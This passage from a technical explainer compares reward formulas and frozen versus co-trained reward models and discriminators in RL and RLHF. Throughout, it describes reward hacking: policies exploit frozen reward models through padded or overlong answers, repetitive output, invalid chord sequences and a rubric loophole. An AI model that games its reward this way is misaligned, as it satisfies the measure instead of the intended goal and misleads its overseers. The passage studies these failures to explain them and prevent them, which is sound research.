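noise ≈ g′(p) · δ + ½ · g″(p) · δ²

For the logarithm, g′(p) = 1/p and g″(p) = −1/p². If the error δ averages zero and is symmetric, then

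average noise ≈ −E[δ²] / (2p²)

variance of noise ≈ Var(δ)/p² + Var(δ²)/(4p⁴)

Both grow rapidly as p approaches zero, so the logarithmic reward is too low on average, and most unreliable, for trajectories that reveal little about their label. These include nearly all trajectories early in training.

If g(q) = q, then g′ is 1 and g″ is 0. The noise is simply δ, which averages zero and has the same variance at every p. Li and colleagues therefore propose the linear reward:

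r_lin = q(y|τ) − p(y)

The table compares the two rewards for 128 equally likely labels and a discriminator error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise sizes are first-order approximations. Each reward's range is the difference between its values at chance and at certainty, which is 4.85 for the logarithmic reward and 0.99 for the linear one.

| Ideal probability of the correct label | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
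|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic reward: standard deviation of noise | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| As a share of its range | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Linear reward: standard deviation of noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| As a share of its range | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Relative to its range, the logarithmic reward is noisier than the linear reward when the ideal probability is below about 0.2, and less noisy above that. Li and colleagues compare the raw variances, but scaling a reward changes its variance without changing which policy is best. The linear reward is still better suited to unstable training because it is less noisy at the start, when the discriminator's errors are largest.

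The linear reward helps when a batch contains both good and bad trajectories. Suppose two good trajectories have ideal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and a bad one has 0.1. The logarithmic reward separates the two good ones by 0.12, but the noise in the bad one's reward has a standard deviation of 0.50. With the linear reward, the difference is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The linear reward doesn't help much in comparing two trajectories with nearly the same p, because g′(p) multiplies both the true difference between them and the noise.

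The Taylor approximation is least accurate at low probabilities, where the noise matters most. If p is 0.1 and the discriminator outputs 0.01, the logarithmic reward is too low by 2.3 nats, which is even worse than the 1.3 nats predicted by the approximation.

The argument also depends on the discriminator's errors averaging to zero. Li and colleagues checked this in the digit task by comparing the discriminator during training with one from a finished run, on 1,000 test images at each of four points in training. The errors averaged close to zero and were nearly symmetric, except at the very beginning. They assume the same holds in other tasks.

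Low noise alone doesn't make a good reward. Li and colleagues also tried g(q) = q⁶, which has little noise at low probabilities but hardly rewards progress there. Raising q from 0 to 0.5 increases the reward by only 0.016. Of the functions they tried in digit recognition, the linear function did best, and q⁶ and the logarithm did worst. The linear function also has a theoretical justification, because if all labels are equally likely, maximising it with an ideal discriminator maximises a version of mutual information based on the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence.

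Later work on adversarial imitation supports the idea that the formula matters, but not that a linear one is always best. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose and recombine reward formulas, and tested 200 of them in a simple video game. The best was an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1:

r(x) = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

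Here x is the logarithm of how much more often the expert takes an action in a given situation than the policy does. At x = −2, which is typical of nearly random behaviour, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at x = 0, compared with 0.9% for the new function. The new function raised performance by 12.5% over GAIL in the game used for the search, and it also did better on most measures in other environments. For an ideal discriminator, sigmoid(x) equals the probability D, so it is the closest equivalent of the linear reward. It did worst of the three S-shaped functions that Chirra and colleagues compared.

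### Clipping the reward

The linear reward is negative when the discriminator gives the correct label a lower probability than the prior. An ideal discriminator should rarely do this, because the label helped to cause the trajectory. A probability below the prior is therefore probably an error, and Li and colleagues replace the negative reward with zero:

r = max( q(y|τ) − p(y), 0 )

With 128 labels, the prior is 0.0078. If q is 0.001, the logarithmic reward is −2.05, the linear reward is −0.0068 and the clipped linear reward is 0.

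Clipping the linear reward added about 23 learned skills in the four-room world, raised accuracy in digit recognition by 1 to 1.5%, and made almost no difference in object counting. Clipping the logarithmic reward added only about 1.5 skills and lowered accuracy in object counting by about 3.5%.

The gain of 23 skills is surprisingly large, since clipping changes the linear reward by at most 0.0078. This may be because the sign of the reward affects exploration. An unfamiliar square usually gets a slightly negative linear reward, which can make it look worse than squares the agent has never tried. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect.

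### How well the clipped linear reward works

Li and colleagues compared the clipped linear reward with the accuracy reward and a clipped logarithmic reward, using three random seeds per experiment. The clipped linear reward learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy in object counting and in digit recognition with two different models. In sample runs of the counting task, the robot trained with the logarithmic reward stopped too early to see the hidden objects, and the one trained with the accuracy reward didn't move at all.

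The improvement was largest in skill discovery. The agent learned to reach every available square, while one trained with the clipped logarithmic reward mostly stayed in the first room. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels. With 128 labels, the probability of the correct one starts much closer to zero than with ten digits, and the logarithmic reward is noisiest when that probability is near zero. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of labels.

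Strouse and colleagues call this failure pessimistic exploration, and they had already found a different remedy for it. When an agent reaches a new place, the discriminator has no data about it and probably gives the correct label a low probability. The agent therefore gets little reward for exploring, even if the new place would be ideal for telling one skill from another.

Their method, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators and gives the policy a bonus when they disagree:

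bonus = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose one discriminator gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 10%, while another gives them 10% and 90%. The average prediction is 50% each, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The bonus is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both discriminators give each label 50%, the bonus is zero. The bonus therefore rewards visits to places where the discriminators lack data, but not behaviour that is truly ambiguous.

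In the four-room world, agents without a bonus never learned more than 30 skills. DISDAIN roughly tripled the number, and the best runs reached about 90. These results cover only the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. Using several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little, while a simple bonus for rarely visited squares worked about as well as DISDAIN. DISDAIN's advantage was clearer on 57 Atari games, where counting visits is impractical. It increased the number of skills learned, while a popular general-purpose exploration bonus did not.

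*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out a weakness in DISDAIN. The bonus disappears once the discriminators have enough data about a place, so if some skills reach it first, the remaining skills get no bonus for going there.

In the four-room world, the clipped linear reward did almost as well as DISDAIN, using only one discriminator and no bonus to tune. This is good evidence that the simpler method can work, but the test used only three seeds and one small environment, so it doesn't show whether the method would match DISDAIN on harder tasks such as Atari.

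### An experiment called "reward hacking"

To test whether noise causes the slow learning, Li and colleagues removed most of it. They trained a digit-recognition model until it stopped improving, froze its discriminator, and used that discriminator to reward a new policy in place of one that was still learning. Training became faster and reached higher accuracy.

With the frozen discriminator, the accuracy, logarithmic and clipped linear rewards performed about equally well. With a learning discriminator, the clipped linear reward came much closer to this level than the other two. It therefore seems to work better because it reduces the effect of noise. The experiment covers only one task and one model. It is also a diagnostic rather than a practical training method, because it requires a discriminator from a run that has already succeeded.

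In this experiment, which Li and colleagues call "reward hacking," the researchers replaced the source of the reward. Reward hacking usually means that a policy exploits errors in its reward, but this policy did not, and digit recognition, which the reward was supposed to improve, did improve. The result does not mean that freezing a reward model is safe in RLHF, where the policy learns to exploit the frozen model's errors.

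### What the work leaves open

The clipped linear reward reduces the effect of noisy rewards but doesn't directly address the other half of the problem, that an untrained policy collects too little information for the discriminator to learn from. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

"Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning" also lists RLHF as an example of IRRL, but leaves tests on language models to future work. The IRRL description fits the original RLHF method of Christiano and colleagues better than the standard recipe, which freezes the reward model.

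The theory covers only discriminators that output a probability for each label. A reward model in RLHF outputs a score with no upper limit, and there is no prior to subtract, so the formula q − p(y) doesn't apply directly. The nearest equivalent is the sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues, which is also a probability rather than the logarithm of one. But they used it with a fixed reward model, so their results don't show whether it would reduce the noise from one that is still learning.

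## Why can freezing the reward model help in one setting and harm in the other?

Freezing a reward model stops its scores from changing, which removes noise but makes any remaining errors permanent. In the digit-recognition experiment of Li and colleagues, the frozen discriminator came from a finished run and its reward depended on the true digit, so a new policy had little to exploit. A reward model in RLHF lacks both advantages because it was trained mostly on answers from before optimisation, and nobody checks the new answers it scores.

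### The three arrangements

The table compares a fixed RLHF reward model with cooperative and adversarial discriminators. The adversarial column covers GAIL and generative adversarial networks (GANs). GANs are an earlier method in which a generator learns to produce data, such as images, that a discriminator can't distinguish from real data.

| | Fixed RLHF reward model | Cooperative discriminator (IRRL) | Adversarial discriminator (GAIL, GANs) |
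|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People's comparisons, collected before the run | The digit, skill number or count that belongs to each trajectory | The known origin of each example: real data or the policy |
| Behaviour the network has seen | Mostly answers from before optimisation | The policy's behaviour throughout the run | Real data and the policy's behaviour throughout the run |
| How the policy gains | By giving answers that score highly, whether good or overrated | By helping the discriminator identify the label | By fooling the discriminator |
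| Typical error | Lasting and exploitable | Noisy and changing | Noisy and changing, and arbitrary for unfamiliar behaviour |
| Typical failure | Overoptimisation | Slow learning and too little exploration | Unstable training, or a policy with very little variety |

Both kinds of discriminator get a label with every new trajectory, so they can keep learning throughout the run. To keep learning, a reward model in RLHF needs people to compare more answers, which is a practical reason to freeze it.

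Cooperation and competition can also occur in the same reward. *ASE* (2022) trained a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield to perform many skills, using the reward

r = −log(1 − D) + β · log q

Here D is one network's estimate of the probability that a movement came from a dataset of recorded motion, q measures how well a second network can identify the intended skill from the movement, and β is a weight. The policy has to produce movements that the first network mistakes for recorded motion and that make the intended skill easy for the second network to identify.

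*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) warns that a generator trained too long against a frozen discriminator may turn many different inputs into the same output. Ho and Ermon update the discriminator before every policy step.

### When the correct score depends on the policy

A perfect reward model for RLHF could stay frozen forever, because the quality of an answer doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. The same is true of a perfect discriminator in digit recognition. By Bayes' rule, the probability of digit y given a series of glimpses is proportional to

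p(y) · P(what the glimpses contain | y, where they are) · P(the policy's choices | earlier glimpses)

The policy chooses where to look without knowing the digit, so the last factor is the same for every y and cancels out. The probability of each digit given the glimpses therefore doesn't depend on which policy chose them.

Skill discovery is different because the agent knows the label. A square that stands for skill 3 in one run may stand for skill 90 in another. A discriminator frozen at the end of a run would reward a new policy for learning that run's arbitrary pairing of squares with skills. Li and colleagues tested a frozen discriminator only in digit recognition, where this problem doesn't arise.

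In adversarial learning, even a perfect discriminator becomes wrong when the policy changes. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, study a student model that learns to imitate a teacher from the teacher's text alone. The discriminator trains on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its ideal score for an answer y is

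score(y) = log( teacher(y) / student(y) ) + constant

The two functions are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to y. The score is high for answers that the teacher gives more often than the student does, even if both give them rarely. Suppose the student has three possible answers when the developer freezes an ideal discriminator:

| | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Ideal score |
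|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Answer B | 39% | 49.9% | −0.25 |
| Answer C | 1% | 0.1% | 2.30 |

A student that maximises this frozen score will always give C, which the teacher gives 1% of the time. An updated discriminator would prevent this, because once the student gave C half the time, C's ideal score would be log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9.

A KL penalty helps only at the right strength. At β = 1, the best policy π* is the student's original probabilities multiplied by teacher/student, which equals the teacher's probabilities. At β = 0.5, the student gives C 9% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it gives C almost every time.

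Taking the discriminator from a finished run doesn't solve the problem either. If imitation has succeeded, the teacher and student give every answer the same probability, so the ideal scores are all equal and a new policy learns nothing from them.

According to *FMP* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, developers who use a discriminator to make a robot's movements look natural have to retrain it for every new policy. Recent methods, including *FMP*, instead train a generative model on recorded motion in advance and freeze it. The reward then depends on how well a movement fits the recordings, so the same model can be reused for many policies. Diwan and colleagues also use a fixed reward, to avoid training two networks against each other.

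### Coverage and the true label

The ideal score doesn't depend on the policy in either RLHF or digit recognition, so policy dependence can't explain why freezing the reward model harms RLHF but helped digit recognition. The explanation likely has two parts.

The first difference is how well the reward model's training data covers the behaviour it later scores. The frozen digit discriminator had trained on glimpses from a policy as it improved from poor to good. The new policy was learning the same task from the beginning, so it would probably go through similar behaviour, on which the discriminator was already accurate. An RLHF reward model is trained mostly on earlier models' answers, so it lacks similar coverage of the answers the new model will give.

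The true label also limits how misleading a frozen discriminator can be. If the glimpses contain no information about which of ten equally common digits is in the image, any discriminator will be right 10% of the time on average, and the policy can't change that. With the accuracy reward, the average reward is the share of digits recognised correctly, which is what the developer wants to increase.

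The average logarithmic reward is also limited, because it can't exceed the mutual information between the digit and the glimpses, however bad the discriminator is. A policy could still raise this average from, say, 0.5 to 1.0 nats while the information falls from 2.0 to 1.2. RLHF has no such limit, because no label accompanies each new answer, so a padded answer can score any number of points more than it deserves.

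This explanation is an inference from how the two settings work. The experiment can't show whether coverage or the true label mattered more, because the frozen discriminator had both.

A direct test would be to freeze a discriminator from early in a run, train a new policy on it, and look for exploitation. The model of Li and colleagues took about 1,200 epochs (passes through the training data) to converge, so researchers could repeat the test with discriminators frozen after 50, 200 and 600 epochs. They would also need an independent measure, such as the accuracy of a fresh discriminator trained on the new policy's glimpses. The policy would be exploiting the frozen discriminator if the reward from that discriminator kept rising while the fresh discriminator's accuracy stalled or fell.

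An early discriminator has had little training and also has poor coverage. To separate the two effects, researchers could also train a discriminator to convergence on glimpses from an early policy only, then freeze it. Policies should exploit this discriminator too if coverage is the main protection against exploitation, but should just learn less if the true label is the main protection. The limit set by the labels suggests that any exploitation would be mild.

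### What happened when researchers froze reward models early

The best evidence that coverage matters comes from a test in which Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout the run. The labels came from the game's true score, so they contained no human error, but they covered only early behaviour. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

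Two experiments with language models come close to the proposed test, although both are adversarial. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. The researchers gave the student one epoch of supervised training, then paused it and trained a discriminator for two epochs to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's.

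In the other experiment, reported in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play a user talking to an AI assistant. One part of the reward came from a much smaller discriminator that judged whether the simulated user's messages looked real. In early trials with a frozen discriminator, the model maximised this part of the reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations.

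The researchers used three detectors and counted a conversation as natural if at least one gave it a score of 0.5 or more for being human.

| Training | Conversations counted as natural |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 68.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without a naturalness reward | 42.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a frozen discriminator | 11.3% |

Using the frozen discriminator was therefore worse than using no naturalness reward. Its small size may have made it easier to exploit, but size can't explain Chi and colleagues' result, because their discriminator started as a copy of the student with an added output for the score.

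These results show that freezing an adversarial discriminator early is dangerous, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage. The correct score also changes with the policy, so the frozen discriminators would have become outdated even without errors. For example, if the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, wrote somewhat longer answers than the student at first, length was real evidence that an answer came from the teacher. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding length even after the student's answers had become longer than the teacher's.

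Freezing worked better in *ASE*. After the humanoid had learned its skills, the researchers froze the discriminator and used it to keep movements natural on new tasks. A new high-level policy chose which skills to use, and the low-level policy from the earlier training carried them out. Earlier work had found that policies exploit fixed discriminators, but *ASE* reports that this problem largely disappeared because the low-level policy restricted what the character could do. This fits the coverage explanation, because the discriminator had trained on the low-level policy's movements and the new policy could act only through that low-level policy.

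A developer can also freeze a discriminator for part of a run. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to generate chords, with one reward for the task and another for sounding like real music. The second reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the chords are real. The discriminator updates only when this reward's average over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The second reward function therefore stays fixed until the policy has begun to fool the discriminator.

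### Is RLHF a case of IRRL?

Li and colleagues list RLHF as an example of IRRL and cite both Christiano and colleagues and the InstructGPT paper. Whether that classification is right depends on whether the reward model keeps learning during the run.

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model kept training on new comparisons of the policy's behaviour, so the policy's actions affected its future reward.

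These runs also had the typical problems of IRRL. Training on the learned reward tended to be less stable than training on the true reward, although average performance on the robot tasks was comparable. The researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that are robust to a changing reward. For Atari, they also trained the reward model for 200 epochs before policy training began, to make the policy less likely to learn something irreversibly bad from an untrained model. They collected comparisons fastest at the start, and had halved the rate by the time the run had doubled in length.

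The standard recipe doesn't fit the definition while PPO is running, because the policy has no effect on a frozen reward model. If the developer later trains another reward model on comparisons of the new policy's answers, the policy and the reward model influence each other, but only between rounds.

Even with continuous feedback, part of the IRRL theory doesn't apply to RLHF. Li and colleagues can replace negative rewards with zero because the label exists before the trajectory and helps cause it. In RLHF, people judge the answer after the policy has written it, and a low score may mean that the answer is bad. Replacing all low scores with zero would discard useful feedback.

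### Clipping and bounding

Limiting the range of a reward can protect against noise or exploitation, depending on which end is limited. The clipped linear reward of Li and colleagues sets a minimum, so a half-trained discriminator can't penalise a policy for unfamiliar behaviour. The sigmoid reward that Fu and colleagues use in RLHF also has a maximum, which limits how much a policy can gain from an overrated answer. A minimum alone wouldn't help with overrated answers, because their scores are already high.

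Clipping the reward at zero can even make exploitation slightly easier. Suppose a frozen discriminator is always certain of one of ten digits, but the glimpses reveal nothing, so it is right 10% of the time. The linear reward is 0.9 for a correct guess and −0.1 for a wrong one, which averages zero. Clipping raises the reward for wrong guesses to zero, so the average rises to 0.09. A policy could therefore gain a little by choosing glimpses that make the discriminator overconfident. A frozen discriminator can't correct this, whereas a co-trained one would learn to be less certain because confident mistakes greatly increase its training loss.

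*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets a minimum and a maximum for each token's reward to stabilise training.

A policy can exploit a frozen discriminator even when the reward is tightly bounded. In Gul and colleagues' method, the naturalness reward is 1 if the discriminator classifies a conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. The policy gains nothing by raising the discriminator's score beyond that threshold. But if a narrow, unnatural style of conversation reliably passes, the policy can still get the full reward by using it every time.

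### Rewarding or penalising disagreement

DISDAIN and the pessimistic ensembles used in RLHF both measure disagreement between several networks, but they use it in opposite ways. In simplified form, both use

reward = average score + λ · disagreement

In DISDAIN λ is positive, and in a pessimistic ensemble it is negative.

The sign of the disagreement term depends on whether the networks get new labels when the policy tries behaviour they disagree about. In skill discovery, every visit to an unfamiliar square produces a new training example with a known label. The discriminators learn from it, their disagreement shrinks and the bonus fades. With a fixed RLHF reward model, trying an unfamiliar answer produces no new label, so the policy risks exploiting an error without helping to correct it.

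Swapping the signs of the disagreement terms would make both problems worse. Penalizing disagreement in skill discovery would discourage exploration even more, and rewarding it in RLHF would draw the policy towards answers with unreliable scores. Freezing the discriminators in DISDAIN would stop their disagreement from shrinking, so the bonus would keep attracting the policy to the same places.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and used their disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show people. They generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and picked those on which the models' predictions varied most. The policy's reward was the average of the three models' normalised scores, with no bonus or penalty for disagreement. Choosing pairs by disagreement directs human effort to where the reward models' predictions are least certain, but on some tasks, choosing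 pairs at random worked better.

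## Does updating the reward model during training prevent exploitation?

Updating the reward model during training can prevent the collapse in quality that a fixed one often causes, but it works dependably only if the reward model keeps receiving reliable outside feedback on which of the policy's new answers are good. This feedback can come from human comparisons, known solutions, a checking program or examples of good work. If it is wrong or missing, updates can leave errors in place or even strengthen them. Updating the reward model also takes more resources and can make training unstable.

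### Fresh human comparisons

The earliest evidence for updating comes from the Pong agents that learned to avoid losing points but not to score. Christiano and colleagues used about 5,500 labels per Atari game whether they collected them at the start or throughout the run, so the difference in results came from the timing of the labels. They concluded that people generally need to give feedback while the policy is learning, not just beforehand.

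The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows why the timing of new comparisons matters. C is rare, bad and overrated, and only comparisons with A or B can correct its score. If people compare two independent answers from the reference policy, only 4% of the pairs contain C and a different answer. After optimisation at β = 0.1, the share rises to 49%. With further optimisation, at β = 0.05, it falls to 11%, because the policy gives C so often that nearly all the other pairs compare C with itself.

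Developers of language models usually update the reward model in rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes retraining Anthropic's reward models and policies about once a week on fresh comparisons. The policy can still exploit the reward model within a round, but the next round's comparisons will then include some of the exploits.

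*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied such rounds with simulated feedback. Overoptimisation tended to lessen with each round, but the gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was safe but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started from other points often did not recover from overoptimisation in early rounds. A policy that nearly always gives C is an extreme example of the problem, because it produces few comparisons that could correct C's score.

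The main obstacle is the cost of human labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison, but people take much longer to compare two long answers from a language model. Most recent methods therefore use a cheaper outside signal.

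### Cooper: a verifier corrected by a rule

In maths, a program can label new answers with almost no effort. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such a program to correct a learned verifier. This verifier is a reward model that estimates whether the policy's answer is correct, given the problem and the known solution.

They wanted a learned verifier because programs often fail to recognise correct answers in an unusual format. They tested Math-Verify, an open-source checker, on 549 correct and 549 wrong answers. Of the 360 answers it accepted, 345 (96%) were correct, but it rejected 204 (37%) of the correct answers.

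To build the verifier, the researchers collected 65,000 answers from 11 language models and labelled them with both Math-Verify and a 4-billion-parameter language model. They kept the 58,700 answers on which the two agreed. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter verifier judged 89.42% of test answers correctly, compared with 79.93% for Math-Verify and 84.38% for the best other learned verifier they tested.

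Cooper then trains the policy and the verifier together. For each problem in a training step:

1. The policy writes 16 answers, and the verifier gives each one a score between 0 and 1.
2. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with the average for that problem and makes above-average answers more probable.
3. Math-Verify checks the 16 answers, and Cooper picks one of the accepted answers at random as the good example.
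4. An assistant language model rewrites this answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify doesn't confirm that the result is wrong, the assistant tries again.
5. The verifier trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

If a problem yields no valid pair, the verifier skips it.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems, using the fixed verifier, the co-trained verifier or Math-Verify as the source of the reward. The table shows the percentage of problems each policy solved. The first six columns are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the last is for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

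| Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | Olympiad-Bench | Math Odyssey | Qwen average | Llama average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 | 54.57 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Fixed verifier | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 | 29.17 | 24.80 |
| Co-trained verifier | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 | 58.02 | 42.69 |

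Two of the paper's printed Qwen averages don't match the individual scores. The paper gives 38.91 for the fixed verifier, but its five scores average 29.17. It also gives 54.93 for the starting model, whose scores average 54.57. The fixed verifier therefore lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with about 16 using the printed averages.

The collapse looked like a typical case of reward hacking. With the fixed verifier, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0, its maximum, around step 120, while accuracy on MATH500 fell sharply. With the co-trained verifier, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

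This is strong evidence that updates can prevent a collapse, but weaker evidence that they raise the best quality a policy can reach. Hong and colleagues write that the policy with the fixed verifier fell from 58% to below 52% on MATH500. Its final score of 29.70 suggests that it fell much further later. Before the collapse, it was about as accurate on this benchmark as the final co-trained policy, which scored 58.05%, so stopping early might have worked as well as co-training here.

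The gain over Math-Verify alone was also small, at 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. The co-trained verifier did better on eight of the ten individual scores, but differences this small could be chance variation between training runs. Math-Verify didn't cause a collapse either, so a developer who has such a checker gains little from adding a learned verifier.

Cooper's updates may have worked because of how it builds its pairs. Suppose the policy learns to use a phrase that adds 3 points to any answer's score, while a correct result adds only 1. A wrong answer with the phrase then scores higher than a correct answer without it. If the assistant keeps the phrase when it rewrites an answer, both answers in the pair get the same 3 points, which cancel out in the loss. The verifier can then lower its loss by giving more weight to correctness. Once a correct result adds more than 3 points,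 a wrong answer with the phrase no longer scores higher than a correct answer without it.

The verifier could also lower its loss by learning to recognise the assistant's rewriting. But its accuracy on the separate test stayed close to 89.7% throughout training, so it doesn't seem to have relied on this much. The updates made the verifier much harder to exploit but barely changed its accuracy on this test, which is the usual way to evaluate a verifier.

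### Generating chords that don't repeat

Co-training can also add a second reward that discourages exploitation of the first. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* describes GAPT, a system that plays chords along with a melody without knowing which notes come next. Fixed reward models score how well the chords fit the melody. A policy trained on these scores learned to repeat a few safe chords, which fit well but are dull to play with.

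GAPT's discriminator counters this by learning to distinguish the policy's chords from those in real songs, which are the outside signal. It receives only the chords, not the melody, and can easily recognise repetitive progressions. The policy also loses reward for breaking certain rules, for example by staying silent too long or playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

The discriminator learns much more slowly than the policy. During the first 200 of 1,000 policy updates, it updates once every five, for a total of 40 updates. After that, it updates only when the policy's recent chords have fooled it enough, as described earlier. This happened 27 times, so the discriminator stayed frozen for about 97% of the last 800 policy updates.

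In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of chord progressions contains.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator (GAPT) | 0.497 | 26.6 |
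| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without making the chords fit worse. The result also held across three training runs per system, where diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which: the supervised model, GAPT, and ReaLchords (an earlier system without a discriminator). GAPT got the highest average ratings for how quickly it adapted, how much control the musicians felt they had, and how well its chords matched the melody, but its lead over ReaLchords was significant only for the first two. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The simulations are better evidence of the discriminator's effect than these ratings, which can't isolate it because ReaLchords also used less training data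 and had no bonus for varied output.

A discriminator that is updated during training can still fail to prevent exploitation. In another test, the researchers removed the penalties for breaking rules, and the policy exploited the remaining rewards by producing sequences that weren't valid chords, even though the discriminator was still training. Restoring one simple rule, the penalty for invalid output, mostly solved the problem.

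### Judging the steps as well as the answer

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator to judge the policy's reasoning too, because a checker of final answers can't detect bad reasoning. The discriminator divides the reasoning into pieces of roughly 320 tokens and marks each as sound or not. The policy's reward is 1 point for a correct final answer plus the share of pieces marked as sound.

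The outside signal consists of known final answers and reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The discriminator gets one reward for distinguishing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from the policy's, and another for approving pieces of reasoning that led to correct answers and rejecting pieces that led to wrong ones. The second reward is noisy because reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may contain many sound steps.

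The researchers measured the effect of updating on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, using a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0% |
| Reward for final answers only | 56.3% |
| With a fixed discriminator | 58.6% |
| With a co-trained discriminator | 61.3% |

Unlike Cooper's fixed verifier, the fixed discriminator here improved the policy. One likely reason is that half of the maximum reward still depended on a correct final answer, so the policy would have lost much of its reward by neglecting correctness. Training was also fairly short, at 400 steps. In this setting, updating the discriminator improved the result but wasn't needed to prevent collapse.

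### Learning from reference answers alone

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no checker during training. In its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), a judge learns to distinguish reference answers from the policy's answers. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference.

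The policy can learn more than the style of the references. In a task such as multiplication, there is little style to copy, and all the references are correct. Once the policy has learned the format, wrong results are the main thing that distinguishes its answers from the references. After training on four-digit multiplication, a small policy was right 94.9% of the time, about the same as one trained with an exact checker (93.8%).

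However, the judge had to be capable enough. In another task, the policy had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy's average score from a checker was 0.72 with a judge of its own size (1.7 billion parameters) and 0.88 with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Training directly on the checker's scores gave 0.86.

Co-training is not always the best use of reference answers, because a developer who has them can instead train the policy to imitate them. Imitation did worse than RAL on multiplication, with an accuracy of 0.5%, but better on a chemistry task. When the policy had to work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure, imitation reached 94.5% and RAL 81.6%.

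Bou and colleagues also compared frozen and co-trained judges for training a policy to write research paper abstracts. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the policy's instructions didn't mention this. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a real abstract to compare with each generated one, and had the information that the real ones were biomedical. The reward it gave rose steadily, but by the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, and most didn't count as clearly biomedical. With a co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they stayed about as varied as at the start.

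This result suggests that updating helped, but it can't show how much. The co-trained judge was Qwen3-14B and had trained on the reference abstracts, while Haiku had only its instructions and one real abstract at a time. A fairer test would train Qwen3-14B on the references and then freeze it.

### Updating a rubric

The same idea works for rubrics. In *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model revises the rubric throughout training. For each prompt, it compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1, which is the outside signal. It uses the highest-scoring answer because any exploit of the rubric is most likely to appear there.

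If the top answer exploits a criterion, the model rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the exploit. Any answer that breaks that prohibition gets a reward of zero. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script, and the policy wrote a Python script. CARE then added a requirement that the script be a sports broadcast or announcement. When the model finds no exploit, it looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns that into a sharper criterion.

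The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks of instruction following and general helpfulness. Higher is better in each column.

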